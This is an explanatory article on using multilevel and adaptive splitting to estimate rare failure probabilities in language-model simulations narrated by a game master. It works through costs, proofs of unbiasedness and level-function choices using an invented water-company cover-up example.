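# Multilevel splitting from saved states to estimate rare failures in language-model simulations

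## Simulations run by a language-model game master, and the cost of counting rare failures

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by simulation. It saves the states of runs that have moved towards the event, starts several new runs from each saved state, and weights the outcomes so that the extra runs do not inflate the estimate. Molecular dynamics and industrial reliability can involve events so unlikely that ordinary simulation would almost never produce them.

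Rare failures are also hard to count in a newer kind of simulation, in which language models play the characters in a story and another language-model component, the *game master*, narrates their world. The game master decides what the characters' actions lead to and tells each character what it observes. Nearly every run may end harmlessly and a very few in disaster, and people studying the simulation want to know whether disaster occurs in one run in a hundred or one in ten thousand. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have applied the full splitting method to a simulation with a game master. But the mathematics is well established, and experiments on text generation and on other simulators give some evidence about whether the method would work.

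### How a game-master simulation works

Social scientists have long used agent-based models, in which many simulated agents each follow simple rules and the modeller observes the result. In a *generative* agent-based model, a language model replaces most of the rules, so the agents can talk, plan and respond to situations that nobody coded in advance. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) proposed the idea under that name in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* and released Concordia, a Google DeepMind software library for building such models. Concordia's design comes from tabletop role-playing games like Dungeons & Dragons, where one player narrates the world and each of the others plays a single character.

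*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest built on the Concordia library that drew 197 participants. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports three classic psychology experiments staged in the same library with simulated subjects.

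Everything that acts in Concordia is an *entity*, which is little more than a named container for the *components* that determine what it can do. One component may hold memories, another a plan, another the character's goals, and each consists of ordinary program code, calls to a language model, or both. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) explains that the rest of the program deals with an entity through two calls. The *observe* call gives it text about what has just happened, and the *act* call requests one action. On an act call, each context component contributes some text, and a single acting component turns the collected text into the action. One context component might, for example, prompt the language model to describe what kind of person the character is. Matyas and colleagues describe the acting component's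 step as completing a pattern, in which memories and observations form the beginning of a passage and the model continues it with whatever the character tries to do next.

A long story does not fit into a language model's input, so each entity keeps a memory bank, a growing store of English sentences. The entity's components query the bank for entries relevant to the current moment. A sentence can go unused for twenty turns and then affect an action on the twenty-first.

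The *engine* is the loop that runs the simulation. According to Google DeepMind's documentation for the library, it requests actions from the agents and has the game master resolve them. In a sequential engine, the characters take turns in an order that the designer fixes or the game master generates. In a simultaneous engine, they all act in the same time step, and in an asynchronous one they act whenever they like, as people do on social media.

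The game master is also an entity, with its own components and memory bank. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind releases Concordia library v2.0*, version 2.0 introduced this uniform treatment, along with the engine and functions for saving a simulation partway through. The 2023 design already kept the state of the world in the game master's memory and in grounded variables, which are quantities such as money or votes that ordinary code tracks exactly so that the narration cannot drift from them.

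### From an attempted action to a recorded event

Suppose the characters run a town's water company and the operations manager acts next. The story also includes a safety inspector, who has no entity and exists only in the game master's narration. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe the order of calls for the 2023 version, in which a turn goes roughly as follows.

The game master first updates its components and sends the manager the part of the world's state that the manager is allowed to see, for instance that an inspection is due on Thursday. It then calls *act* on the manager. The manager's components assemble their text, and the language model returns an attempt, such as "The manager phones the inspector to confirm the visit." Nothing has happened in the simulated world yet. The game master's components take in the attempt, and their states together form the context for a chain of model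 calls. The chain ends in an *event statement*, a sentence that determines what happened, such as "The inspector, who has privately agreed with the mayor to look away, confirms the visit for Thursday."

The game master stores the event statement in its memory bank. The components update once more, adjusting any grounded variable that the event has changed, and one of them may end the run. The game master then sends observations only to the characters it judges to have noticed something. The manager learns that the visit will go ahead but learns nothing about the mayor. The inspector's promise is therefore now recorded only in the game master's memory.

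In slightly simplified form, the 2023 paper writes the steps as random draws from the language model's distribution $p$:

$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^a(\mathbf{z}_t)), \qquad e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{z}_t), a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^o(\mathbf{z}_{t+1}))$$

Here $a_t$ is the attempted action, $e_t$ the event statement and $o_{t+1}$ an observation. The symbol $\mathbf{z}$ stands for the states of an entity's components (the character's in the first expression, the game master's in the other two), and each $f$ is a formatting function that turns those states into a prompt. The components refresh themselves by a similar draw:

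$$z^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^i(\mathbf{z}_t, \mathbf{m}_t))$$

where $\mathbf{m}_t$ is the contents of the memory bank.

Because the steps are random draws, the same opening can lead to different endings, and a run has some probability of ending in failure. The *full state* of a run is everything that affects the probabilities of what happens next. It includes the game master's memory, because the event depends on the game master's components, which depend on that memory. A transcript of what the characters said and saw is only part of the full state.

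### A water company with a secret

An invented case with round numbers makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The failure is that the water company issues a false safety report within 40 turns, counting one character's action and its outcome as one turn. A run gets there through four levels, which are marks of progress towards the failure:

1. A manager learns of a fault in the system.
2. Someone proposes hiding it.
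3. A majority of the managers agrees.
4. The company issues the false report.

A run reaches the first level with probability 0.1, and from each level it reaches the next with probability 0.1. The failure therefore has probability $0.1^4 = 0.0001$, or one in ten thousand.

The last step hides something. In 20% of the runs that reach level three, the game master's memory contains the inspector's agreement to look away, and no character knows of it. In those runs the false report follows with probability 0.46. In the other 80% it follows with probability 0.01. The average is

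$$0.2 \times 0.46 + 0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.092 + 0.008 = 0.1,$$

which agrees with the figure for the step as a whole. But 92% of the false reports come from the fifth of cases in which the inspector has agreed. Two runs at level three can look identical to every character in them while one is 46 times as likely as the other to end in the failure.

### Counting failures directly

The obvious way to estimate the probability of failure is *direct sampling*, which means running the whole simulation $N$ times independently and dividing the number of failures by $N$. This method doesn't require defining levels or saving states mid-run, and the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure equals the true probability $p$. However, the estimate is imprecise when $p$ is small.

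Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, give the standard calculation. Each run contributes a 1 if it fails and a 0 if it does not, and such a quantity has variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging over $N$ independent runs divides the variance by $N$. The *relative error* is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true probability:

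$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}$$

Setting this equal to a target $\epsilon$ and solving for the number of runs gives $N = (1-p)/(\epsilon^2 p)$. For $p = 0.0001$ and a relative error of 10%, that is $0.9999/(0.01 \times 0.0001) = 999{,}900$, about a million runs. The figures for smaller samples from the water company are discouraging:

| Runs | Expected failures | Chance of seeing none | Relative error |
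|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 316% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 10 | below 0.01% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | practically zero | 10% |

*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) notes that an estimate of a tiny probability is meaningful only if its error is small relative to that probability. If a failure occurs once in ten thousand runs and a thousand runs produce none, the estimate of zero is within 0.0001 of the truth, but we would get the same estimate for a failure that never occurs. Raising the allowed relative error from 10% to 30% reduces the number of runs needed, but only to about 111,000.

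### What the runs cost

A million runs of a conventional simulation may take an afternoon to compute. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) measured how running time changes when even one agent in an otherwise conventional model consults a language model. They used statistical model checking, a family of techniques that estimate a property of a system from simulated runs, such as the probability that an event occurs by step 60, and attach a statistical guarantee to the estimate. Their tool, MultiVeStA, treats the simulator as a black box. It needs only to reset the simulation, advance it one step and read off the quantity of interest, and it launches independent runs until the estimate is as precise as the user requested. For a failure probability, this amounts to direct sampling with an automatic stopping rule.

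The model was Thomas Schelling's segregation model, in which agents of two groups live on a grid and move to an empty cell when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. All agents but one compared group labels. The remaining agent received a sentence from each neighbour, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful", and a language model running on the researchers' own machine had to sort the neighbours into similar and different. The change made no detectable difference to the simulation. With and without it, the share of contented agents rose from about 0.65 to about 1 within 60 steps.

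Twenty runs took about 2 seconds without the language model and 8,917 seconds with it. With the model, each run made 61 calls of about 7.3 seconds each, or roughly 446 seconds in total. At that rate, a million runs done one after another would take about 14 years.

Twenty runs were enough for Blando and colleagues because they were estimating the average share of contented agents, which hardly varied from run to run, and needed a 95% confidence interval no wider than 0.1. An interval that wide would be useless for the water company, whose failure probability is 0.0001. A 10% relative error in that probability corresponds to a 95% interval about 0.00004 wide.

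The Schelling case also makes very light use of a language model, with a single agent, a one-line task and no game master. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a closer guide to the cost of a full simulation. It reports a run of Concordia, using Concordia's own agent and game-master components, that covered seven simulated days and 420 scheduled actions across ten characters. The run took 605.54 minutes and cost an estimated 102.69 US dollars in model calls, or about 86 seconds and 24 cents per action. If a turn at the water company cost the same, one run of 40 turns would cost nearly 10 dollars and a million runs almost 10 million. This is a rough extrapolation from a single run, and the cost would depend on the model, the number of characters and the length of their memories.

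Direct sampling is easy to spread over many machines because the runs are independent. That would shorten the 14 years, but it wouldn't reduce the number of model calls, which account for most of the expense. Smaller models could lower the bill, but of the four sizes that Blando and colleagues tried, the two smallest failed preliminary checks, and one of them got stuck when it had to classify three neighbours at once. Better engineering helps more. Gong and colleagues built their own framework, which covered the same seven days for 6.83 dollars, a fifteenth of the price. Applied to the water company, that saving would still leave a bill of about 650,000 dollars for one probability in one scenario, and a change to the prompts or the model could mean paying it again.

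## How splitting works and when its estimate is unbiased

Most of that money would go to uneventful runs. In nine out of ten runs at the water company, no manager learns of the fault. Splitting spends less on such runs and more on those that have already moved towards the failure.

Kahn and Harris described splitting in 1951 for nuclear shielding, where very few particles get through a barrier, and credited the idea to John von Neumann, according to *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time* (Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock, 2021). In their version, a particle that enters a more important region splits in two, and each copy carries half the weight. Other researchers rediscovered the method many times. In the 1990s, Villén-Altamirano and Villén-Altamirano developed RESTART, a form of splitting, to estimate how often telecommunications networks lose packets of data. *Multilevel Splitting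 for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999) then worked out how many copies to make and when the method is efficient. Splitting leaves the simulation's probabilities unchanged, while importance sampling, the other main technique for rare events, changes them to make the event more common and then corrects for the change. Glasserman and colleagues warn that a badly chosen change can give worse results than ordinary simulation.

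### A small probability as a product of larger ones

Splitting needs a *level function*, a number computed from the run so far that is meant to rise as the failure comes nearer. For the water company it could be 0 at the start and then 1, 2, 3 and 4 as the run passes the four marks of progress. Let $A_i$ be the event that a run reaches level $i$, and let the last of these, $A_J$, be the failure itself. If every run that reaches a level has also reached the ones below it, then

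$$p = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_J \mid A_{J-1}) = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_J.$$

This identity holds whether or not the steps are independent. A few hundred runs are enough to estimate each of the water company's four factors of 0.1 reasonably well, so estimating all four should take far less compute than estimating their product, 0.0001, directly.

The factor $p_2$ is difficult to estimate because it is conditional on reaching level one. The runs used to estimate it must start from the states that runs are in when they reach that level, so splitting saves those states as they occur and starts new runs from them.

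### Fixed effort, step by step

*Fixed effort* is the easiest version to budget for, because the researcher chooses the number of runs per level, $n$, in advance.

1. Start $n$ independent runs from the opening of the story. Stop each one when it first reaches level one or when the story ends.
2. For every run that reached level one, save its *entry state*, which is the state of the run at the moment it first reached the level. The saved record is a *checkpoint*. If $N_1$ runs got there, note the fraction $N_1/n$.
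3. Pick one of the saved entry states at random and *restore* it, which means rebuilding a running simulation from the checkpoint. Continue it with new random draws until it reaches level two or ends.
4. Repeat step 3 until $n$ runs have started from level one. Each pick is independent, so one entry state may serve several times and another not at all.
5. Note the fraction $N_2/n$ that reached level two, save the new entry states, and go on in the same way to the last level. If no run reaches some level, stop and report an estimate of zero.
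6. Multiply the fractions:

$$\hat p = \frac{N_1}{n} \times \frac{N_2}{n} \times \cdots \times \frac{N_J}{n}.$$

In the water company example, suppose $n$ is 1,000. Of the first 1,000 runs, 103 reach level one. Of the 1,000 runs restarted from those 103 entry states, 96 reach level two. Of the next 1,000, restarted from those 96 states, 108 reach level three, and of the last 1,000, restarted from those 108, 94 end in a false report. The estimate is $0.103 \times 0.096 \times 0.108 \times 0.094$, or about 0.0001. The procedure used 4,000 partial runs and produced 94 failures to read. At that failure rate, 4,000 full runs of direct sampling would have had a 67% chance of producing none.

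The failure has to happen within 40 turns, so the turn number is part of the full state. A run restored at turn 25 has 15 turns left, and a program that restarted the count would give it too many turns in which to fail.

### Fixed splitting and RESTART

*Fixed splitting* sets the number of copies instead of the number of runs. Every run that reaches level $i$ continues as $R_i$ copies, each with $1/R_i$ of the weight of its parent. If $N_0$ runs start and $N_J$ copies end in failure, the estimate is

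$$\hat p = \frac{N_J}{N_0 R_1 R_2 \cdots R_{J-1}}.$$

Glasserman and colleagues showed in 1999 that the best number of copies is about $1/p_i$, so that on average one copy from each split reaches the next level. With more copies, the number of runs grows geometrically from level to level, and with fewer it shrinks. When $1/p_i$ isn't a whole number, the program can draw the number of copies at random and use its mean in the weights without biasing the estimate.

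Researchers don't know the $p_i$ beforehand. Suppose they make ten copies because each step at the water company seems to have probability 0.1, but the true probability is 0.2. A thousand starting runs then lead to 2,000 runs from level one, 4,000 from level two and 8,000 from level three. When every turn costs money, fixed effort is safer because it has a known limit on the number of runs. However, its variance is harder to analyse, according to Hodgson and colleagues.

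The two methods above split a run only when it first reaches a level, whereas RESTART splits it every time it crosses a level upward. At the water company, a majority of the managers might agree to hide the fault, change their minds and agree again, and RESTART would split the run both times. Its inventors recommended levels with a probability of about 0.14 each and about seven copies. Weighted ensemble sampling, a relative of splitting, redistributes its runs at regular time intervals rather than when they cross a level.

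### Why the estimate is right on average

Splitting heavily favours promising runs, but the *bias* of its estimate, the gap between the estimate's average and the true probability, is zero under conditions that a short proof identifies. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1996) gives the argument for the simplest case, taking the average one level at a time. Hodgson and colleagues credit the rigorous proof for simulations that move in discrete steps to Amrein and Künsch (2011), who repaired a gap in an earlier argument and covered both fixed splitting and fixed effort.

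The proof for fixed effort uses the *committor* $h(s)$ of a state $s$, which is the probability that a run continued from $s$ ends in the failure. The committor of the opening is $p$, the probability we want to estimate, and the committor of a run that has already failed is 1. Let $H_i$ be the average committor of the entry states saved at level $i$.

Now restore one run from an entry state $s$ at level $i$. Give it a score of zero if it ends without reaching level $i+1$, and otherwise a score equal to the committor of its new entry state. On average this score equals $h(s)$, because a run from $s$ can fail only by passing level $i+1$. The program picks $s$ at random from the saved states, so the average score of a restored run is $H_i$. The $n$ scores add up to $N_{i+1}H_{i+1}$. Therefore

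$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{N_{i+1}}{n}H_{i+1} \;\middle|\; \text{all runs up to level } i\right] = H_i.$$

Multiply both sides by the fractions already recorded, and define

$$M_i = \frac{N_1}{n}\cdots\frac{N_i}{n}\,H_i.$$

The equation then means that, given everything up to level $i$, the expected value of $M_{i+1}$ is $M_i$. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. This one starts at $p$, and it ends at $\hat p$ because every entry state at the last level is a failure, so $H_J = 1$. The expected value of $\hat p$ is therefore $p$.

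Running the algorithm doesn't require knowing the committor, which appears only in the proof. The proof holds even if $n$ is small, the levels are poorly placed, or some entry states are more likely than others to lead to failure. A poor level function makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The proof does, however, depend on three conditions.

**The checkpoint restores the full state.** Runs restored from $s$ have an average score of $h(s)$ only if their futures have the same probabilities as the saved run's future. In a game-master simulation, the full state includes the turn number, the grounded variables and the memory banks of the characters and the game master. If the checkpoint omits some of the game master's memory, the restored runs may have a different probability of failure, and running more of them won't correct the estimate.

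**Each branch gets fresh, independent randomness.** Copies that resume from the same saved random-number seed produce identical runs, so ten of them give no more information than one. In a language-model simulation, a cache that returns a stored reply to a repeated prompt would have the same effect. Resetting the generator to one fixed seed at every restore can be worse, because the draws that took a run to one level are then reused at the next, and the averaging step in the proof that the estimate is unbiased no longer holds.

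**Every failing run counts as having passed each level.** Suppose one manager at the water company issues the false report alone, without a vote. If the program records that run as stuck at level two, the estimate leaves out this route to the failure. Giving the failure the highest value of the level function prevents this, because a run that fails then passes all the remaining levels at that moment. A single event statement can also move a run past two levels at once. The same entry state then serves for both levels, and any run restored from it passes the second level immediately.

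The last condition also rules out stopping runs that look hopeless, such as one where the managers have already voted to report the fault honestly, even though stopping them would save model calls. In their 1996 paper, Glasserman and colleagues calculated the effect of this in a simple queue where customers arrive half as fast as the server can handle them. The rare event was that the queue grew to 20 customers before it emptied. When the program abandoned any run that had fallen five customers below its starting level, the average estimate was 81% of the true value. With a margin of ten customers, it was 99.6%. Stopping runs this way always makes the average estimate too low, because some of the abandoned runs would have recovered and reached the rare event.

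### Levels chosen from the runs themselves

Choosing good fixed levels requires some idea of how likely a run is to get from each level to the next. *Adaptive multilevel splitting*, which Cérou and Guyader introduced in 2007, chooses the levels as it goes. It starts $n$ runs, lets them all finish, ranks them by the highest value of the level function each reached, and removes the lowest $k$. To replace each removed run, it picks a surviving run at random, copies it up to the point where it first exceeded the highest level any removed run reached, and continues from there with new random draws. It then multiplies the running estimate by the fraction of runs that survived, and repeats from the ranking step until the level passes a preset top value. Finally, it multiplies the estimate by the fraction of the final runs that ended in failure.

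A run may need to be restarted from any turn, and which one can't be predicted, so the program has to save a checkpoint at every turn. A 40-turn run at the water company would leave up to 40 checkpoints, compared with at most one per run under fixed effort.

The estimate is still unbiased even though the levels now depend on the same runs that produce it. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* for any level function, any number of runs and any $k$. They again use a martingale, this time with random levels. The crucial requirement is that the choice of a level depends only on what the runs did up to that level. The failure must also lie strictly above the top value. On a scale from 0 to 10 with the failure at 10, the top value could be 9.

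Their proof requires removing every run whose maximum is at or below the chosen level, even if ties mean removing more than $k$, and starting each replacement from a state strictly above that level. To show what happens when these conditions are not met, the 2018 paper simulated a particle that drifts towards one barrier and rarely reaches the opposite one. Each figure below is for 100 runs per repetition.

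| Method | Less rare case | Rarer case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct algorithm | 0.00036 | $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| Removes exactly $k$ runs despite ties | 0.00017 | $1.4 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| Also restarts from states at the level | 0.00033 | $6.1 \times 10^{-11}$ |

The worst of these errors is a factor of nearly 100, although the particle's position varies continuously and ties were only occasional. Ties would be routine if the level function were a rating from 0 to 10. Suppose 100 runs all reach a rating of at least 3, and 62 of them never get past it. A correct program removes all 62 and multiplies the estimate by 0.38. An incorrect one removes a single run at a time, multiplies by 0.99 and restarts the replacement from a state rated exactly 3. Only about 38% of the replacements get past 3, so clearing the 62 takes about 163 rounds and multiplies the estimate by $0.99^{163}$, or about 0.19,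 which is half the correct factor for this level.

If all the runs have the same maximum and it lies below the failure level, no run is left to copy. The estimate is then zero, and that zero must stay in the average.

*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) breaks ties by attaching an extra random number to each sample. It proves that with many samples, adaptive levels are as precise as optimally placed fixed levels, but the proof assumes that the score has a continuous distribution around each level. A rating with eleven values doesn't meet this assumption and allows at most ten thresholds. Bréhier and colleagues show that for a score with finitely many values, the adaptive algorithm amounts to going through those values in order. It is simpler with such a rating to fix the thresholds in advance and use fixed effort.

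### What the water company would cost in the ideal case

How much splitting saves depends on the variance, which is easy to calculate if all entry states at a level are equally likely to lead to the next. Suppose for now that every run that reaches a level at the water company has probability 0.1 of reaching the next. Then it makes no difference which entry states the program picks, so each $N_i$ is the number of successes in $n$ independent trials, and the four fractions are independent of one another.

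The relative variance of one fraction, which is its variance divided by the square of its mean, is

$$\frac{1-p_i}{n p_i} = \frac{0.9}{0.1\,n} = \frac{9}{n}.$$

For a product of independent factors, add 1 to each relative variance, multiply, and subtract 1:

$$\left(1+\frac{9}{n}\right)^4 - 1 \approx \frac{36}{n}.$$

A relative error of 10% means a relative variance of 0.01, so $n$ must be about 3,600. Four levels then require 14,400 partial runs, which give the same precision as about a million full runs.

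A run of the Schelling model takes 446 seconds, so 14,400 runs done one after another take about 74 days, compared with 14 years for a million. The 74 days is an upper limit, because a partial run stops when it reaches the next level and a restored run has fewer turns left. A full run in Concordia costs nearly 10 dollars, so the 14,400 runs would cost at most about 140,000 dollars there, and about 9,400 dollars in the cheaper framework of Gong and colleagues. The runs within a level can go in parallel, but each level can start only after the previous one finishes.

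In their earlier analysis of the ideal case, Bréhier and colleagues note that, for a given number of levels, the variance is smallest when all the steps have the same probability. Unequal steps of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01 also multiply to 0.0001, but the relative variance rises from $36/n$ to $113/n$, and the same precision takes three times as many runs. The number of levels is less critical. The same formula, with equal steps and a relative error of 10%, gives approximately:

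| Levels | Probability of each step | Runs per level | Total partial runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct sampling) | 0.0001 | 999,900 | 999,900 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 19,800 | 39,600 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 3,600 | 14,400 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 2,185 | 13,110 |
| 12 | 0.46 | 1,385 | 16,620 |

A single well-placed intermediate level reduces the number of runs by a factor of 25. Going from four levels to six changes little.

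For adaptive splitting that removes one run at a time, the ideal relative variance is about $-\ln p / n$, which is $9.2/n$ for the water company. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 920 starting runs and 8,500 replacements, or roughly 9,400 runs in all. This takes less compute than fixed effort, but each replacement has to wait for the previous one, and the formula assumes that the level function varies continuously.

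The water company as first described departs from the ideal case because the last step has probability 0.46 in the fifth of runs where the inspector has agreed to look away and 0.01 in the rest. Glasserman and colleagues (1996) show that such differences between entry states add a term to the variance even when the program restores everything correctly. If the agreement arises separately in each run on the way from level two to level three, about 360 of the 3,600 runs supply entry states at level three, and the relative variance of their success probabilities is 3.24. The extra term is $3.24/360$, or 0.009, which nearly doubles the total relative variance. The relative error rises from 10% to about 14%, and bringing it back to 10% would take about 27,000 partial runs. Splitting is still far more efficient than direct simulation, but it would do better with a level function that accounted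 for the inspector's agreement.

### Shared ancestors and the margin of error

A fixed-effort procedure with 3,600 runs per level ends with about 360 failures, but these are not independent, because many share an entry state at level three and many more share one at level one. If the game master wrote something unusual in one early run, dozens of the final failures may have inherited it. In one of the simulations in the 2018 paper by Bréhier and colleagues, all 20 final runs descended from two of the original runs.

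Treating the final failures as independent would therefore usually give too narrow a margin of error. The simplest remedy is to repeat the entire procedure $K$ times from the opening, with nothing shared between repetitions. This gives $K$ independent estimates. Their mean is the final estimate, and their standard deviation $s$ gives an approximate 95% confidence interval:

$$\bar p \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

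When $K$ is small the multiplier should be a little larger, about 2.1 for 20 repetitions.

Twenty repetitions of the procedure with 180 runs per level use 14,400 partial runs in total, the same as one procedure with 3,600 runs per level. In the ideal case, each repetition has a relative error of 46% and their mean has a relative error of 10.4%, only slightly worse than the single large procedure. Each repetition is unbiased, so their mean is too. Small repetitions are also easy to spread over many machines, which is why Bréhier and colleagues recommend many small ones over a few large ones.

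One can estimate the uncertainty from a single run of the procedure. Lagnoux, in *Rare Event Simulation*, derives confidence intervals from the theory of branching processes, which describes populations whose members have random numbers of offspring. *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting in the Small Noise Asymptotics* (2022) proposes a simpler formula based on the family tree of the copies, but it is accurate only for large samples and for systems with little randomness. A language-model simulation is unlikely to have so little randomness, so repeating the procedure independently is safer.

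Splitting gives unbiased estimates of the failure probability and of the probability of failing by a particular route. The estimated share of failures that took that route can still be biased, because it is a ratio of two estimates. To find the share of false reports that involved the inspector's promise, the researcher should average, over all the repetitions, the estimated probability of a false report that involved the promise, then divide by the average estimated probability of any false report. Counting promises among the failures of a single repetition can mislead badly.

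### Why a typical estimate can be too low

An estimator can be right on average and still give too low an answer most of the time. With only 10 runs per level in the ideal water company example, there is a 35% chance at each level that no run reaches the next one. Only 18% of repetitions get through all four levels, and the other 82% give an estimate of zero. The smallest nonzero estimate is $0.1^4$, which is the true value, and the nonzero estimates average more than five times that. The mean of all repetitions is exactly 0.0001, but someone who ran the procedure once would probably conclude that the failure never happens.

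Adaptive splitting's estimates are skewed in the same way, but less severely. In the ideal case, the median estimate is about 62% of the true probability with 10 runs and within 1% of it with 920.

Larger samples don't always remove the problem, especially when there are several routes to the failure and the level function favours the wrong one. Bréhier and colleagues studied a particle that moves between two valleys through either an upper or a lower channel. At the lowest temperature for which they report detailed results, about three quarters of the probability of a crossing came from the upper channel. They repeated adaptive splitting six million times, with 100 runs in each repetition, using the particle's horizontal position as the level function. Of the repetitions that produced any crossing, only 0.04% did so entirely through the upper channel, but their estimates were nearly 8,000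 times as large as those from repetitions that used only the lower channel.

The mean of the six million estimates was $6.5 \times 10^{-11}$, but it fell to $1.0 \times 10^{-11}$ without the 1,000 largest. A researcher with a few hundred repetitions would very likely have seen none of those large values, and so would have got an answer several times too low with a narrow confidence interval. Specialists call this *apparent bias*. When the level function was the distance from the starting point, both channels got a fair share of the runs, and removing the 1,000 largest estimates lowered the mean only from $6.2 \times 10^{-11}$ to $4.8 \times 10^{-11}$.

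The inspector's promise could have a similar effect at the water company. With 50 runs per level, about five reach level three, and in roughly a third of the repetitions none of those five contains the promise. Those repetitions estimate the probability of the last step at about 0.01 instead of 0.1, so their final estimates are ten times too low. The other repetitions are high enough to balance them on average, but only if the researcher takes the plain mean of all the estimates. Taking the median, averaging the logarithms or discarding a suspiciously large estimate would introduce bias.

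Bréhier and colleagues advise running the method with several level functions and adding repetitions until the confidence intervals overlap. All the level functions should lead to the same probability, so a persistent disagreement means at least one interval is too narrow. At a still lower temperature, the intervals from their three level functions did not all overlap even after six million repetitions.

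## Measuring progress towards failure in a story

Almost any level function gives an unbiased estimate, but a poor one can make the estimate too noisy to use. Physical simulations often have a natural level function, such as how far a particle has travelled through a shield, but stories don't. The water company's four marks of progress rank some runs in the wrong order, even though they look reasonable.

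### The ideal level function

The best level function is the committor, the probability that a run continued from its present state ends in the failure. According to *On a New Class of Score Functions to Estimate Tail Probabilities* (Bréhier and Lelièvre, 2018), adaptive splitting with many runs has its smallest variance when the committor is the level function. With any level function, the variance is at most about twice that of direct sampling with the same number of starting runs. But splitting also has to generate replacement runs, so with a bad level function it can need more computation than direct sampling to reach the same accuracy.

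A level function only has to put runs in the right order. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (Jegourel, Legay and colleagues, 2015) defines an ideal score as one that ranks one partial run above another exactly when the first has the greater chance of ending in the event. Rating two partial runs 3 and 7 works as well as using their true probabilities, 0.001 and 0.01, if the order is right and the levels are well placed.

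The water company's four marks fail this test. Suppose the inspector decides whether to look away after someone has proposed hiding the fault and before the managers vote. The promise is secret, so it doesn't affect the vote. The committors are then:

| State of the run | Committor |
|---|---|
| Level two, inspector undecided | 0.01 |
| Level two, inspector has promised | 0.046 |
| Level two, inspector has refused | 0.001 |
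| Level three, inspector has promised | 0.46 |
| Level three, inspector has refused | 0.01 |

A run at level two with the promise ranks lower on the four marks than a run at level three without the promise, but it is 4.6 times as likely to end in a false report.

Computing the committor is as hard as the original problem. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain why for text written by a single language model. The committor of a state is the average committor of the states that can follow it:

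$$h(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,h(s').$$

Each term on the right needs the same calculation, and so on to the end of the text. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has 50,257 possible tokens (words or pieces of words) at every step, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token continuations. At the start of the story, the committor equals $p$.

Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre (2026), in *Approximating committor functions*, point out that small committors, like other small probabilities, are hard to estimate by direct sampling. A water-company run at level one has a committor of 0.001, so estimating it with a relative error of 10% would take about 100,000 continuations from that single state.

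A rough substitute can work well. Bréhier and Lelièvre simulated a randomly moving particle that had a probability of 0.00016 of finishing beyond a boundary, and used a simple score based on its position and the time. With 100 starting runs, the variance of the splitting estimate was 4.5 times the ideal value but only 1/156 of the variance of direct sampling with 100 runs. Each repetition also needed about 870 replacement runs. Even if each of those had taken as much computation as a full run, splitting would have been about 16 times as efficient as direct sampling.

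### What counts as a failure

A mistake in the level function usually costs only precision, whereas a mistake in the definition of failure changes the probability being estimated. Suppose a language-model judge decides whether each finished run contains a false report. It misses 1% of the real ones and raises a false alarm in one harmless run in a thousand. Splitting then estimates

$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.001 \times 0.9999 \approx 0.0011,$$

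which is eleven times the true probability. More runs would only make the wrong answer more precise.

Jegourel and colleagues require, at minimum, that a score reach its top value exactly when the event has happened. Bréhier and Lelièvre require only that every failing run pass the top threshold. Other runs may pass it too, because the last step counts how many of the runs above the threshold actually failed. Yang and colleagues use a yes-or-no test to detect the event and a separate, smoother signal to guide the search.

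The water company could therefore use a detector that takes little compute and flags anything resembling a false report, then have people read the flagged runs and count only the real failures. This removes the false alarms without biasing the estimate. It can't recover failures that the detector missed, so the detector should flag too much rather than too little. Where possible, ordinary code should determine whether a report is false, for example by comparing the figures in the issued report with the grounded variable that records the fault.

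### Candidate level functions

No published study seems to have compared level functions in a game-master simulation, so much of what follows about judges, embeddings and internal representations is inferred from how they work.

Progress can be measured with counters and flags kept by code. The water company's program could record whether a manager knows of the fault, whether anyone has proposed hiding it and how many managers agree. This option needs the least computation, adding almost none to each turn. It always gives the same score for the same state, and it can count individual votes as small steps towards a majority. However, the designer has to foresee the routes to failure. If a manager quietly edited the test data, no flag would change until the report came out. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) describes how software can find the routes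 itself in conventional models, by working backwards from the failure and counting the fewest events still needed. That search needs a complete list of possible events, which a story doesn't have because the game master can always invent new ones.

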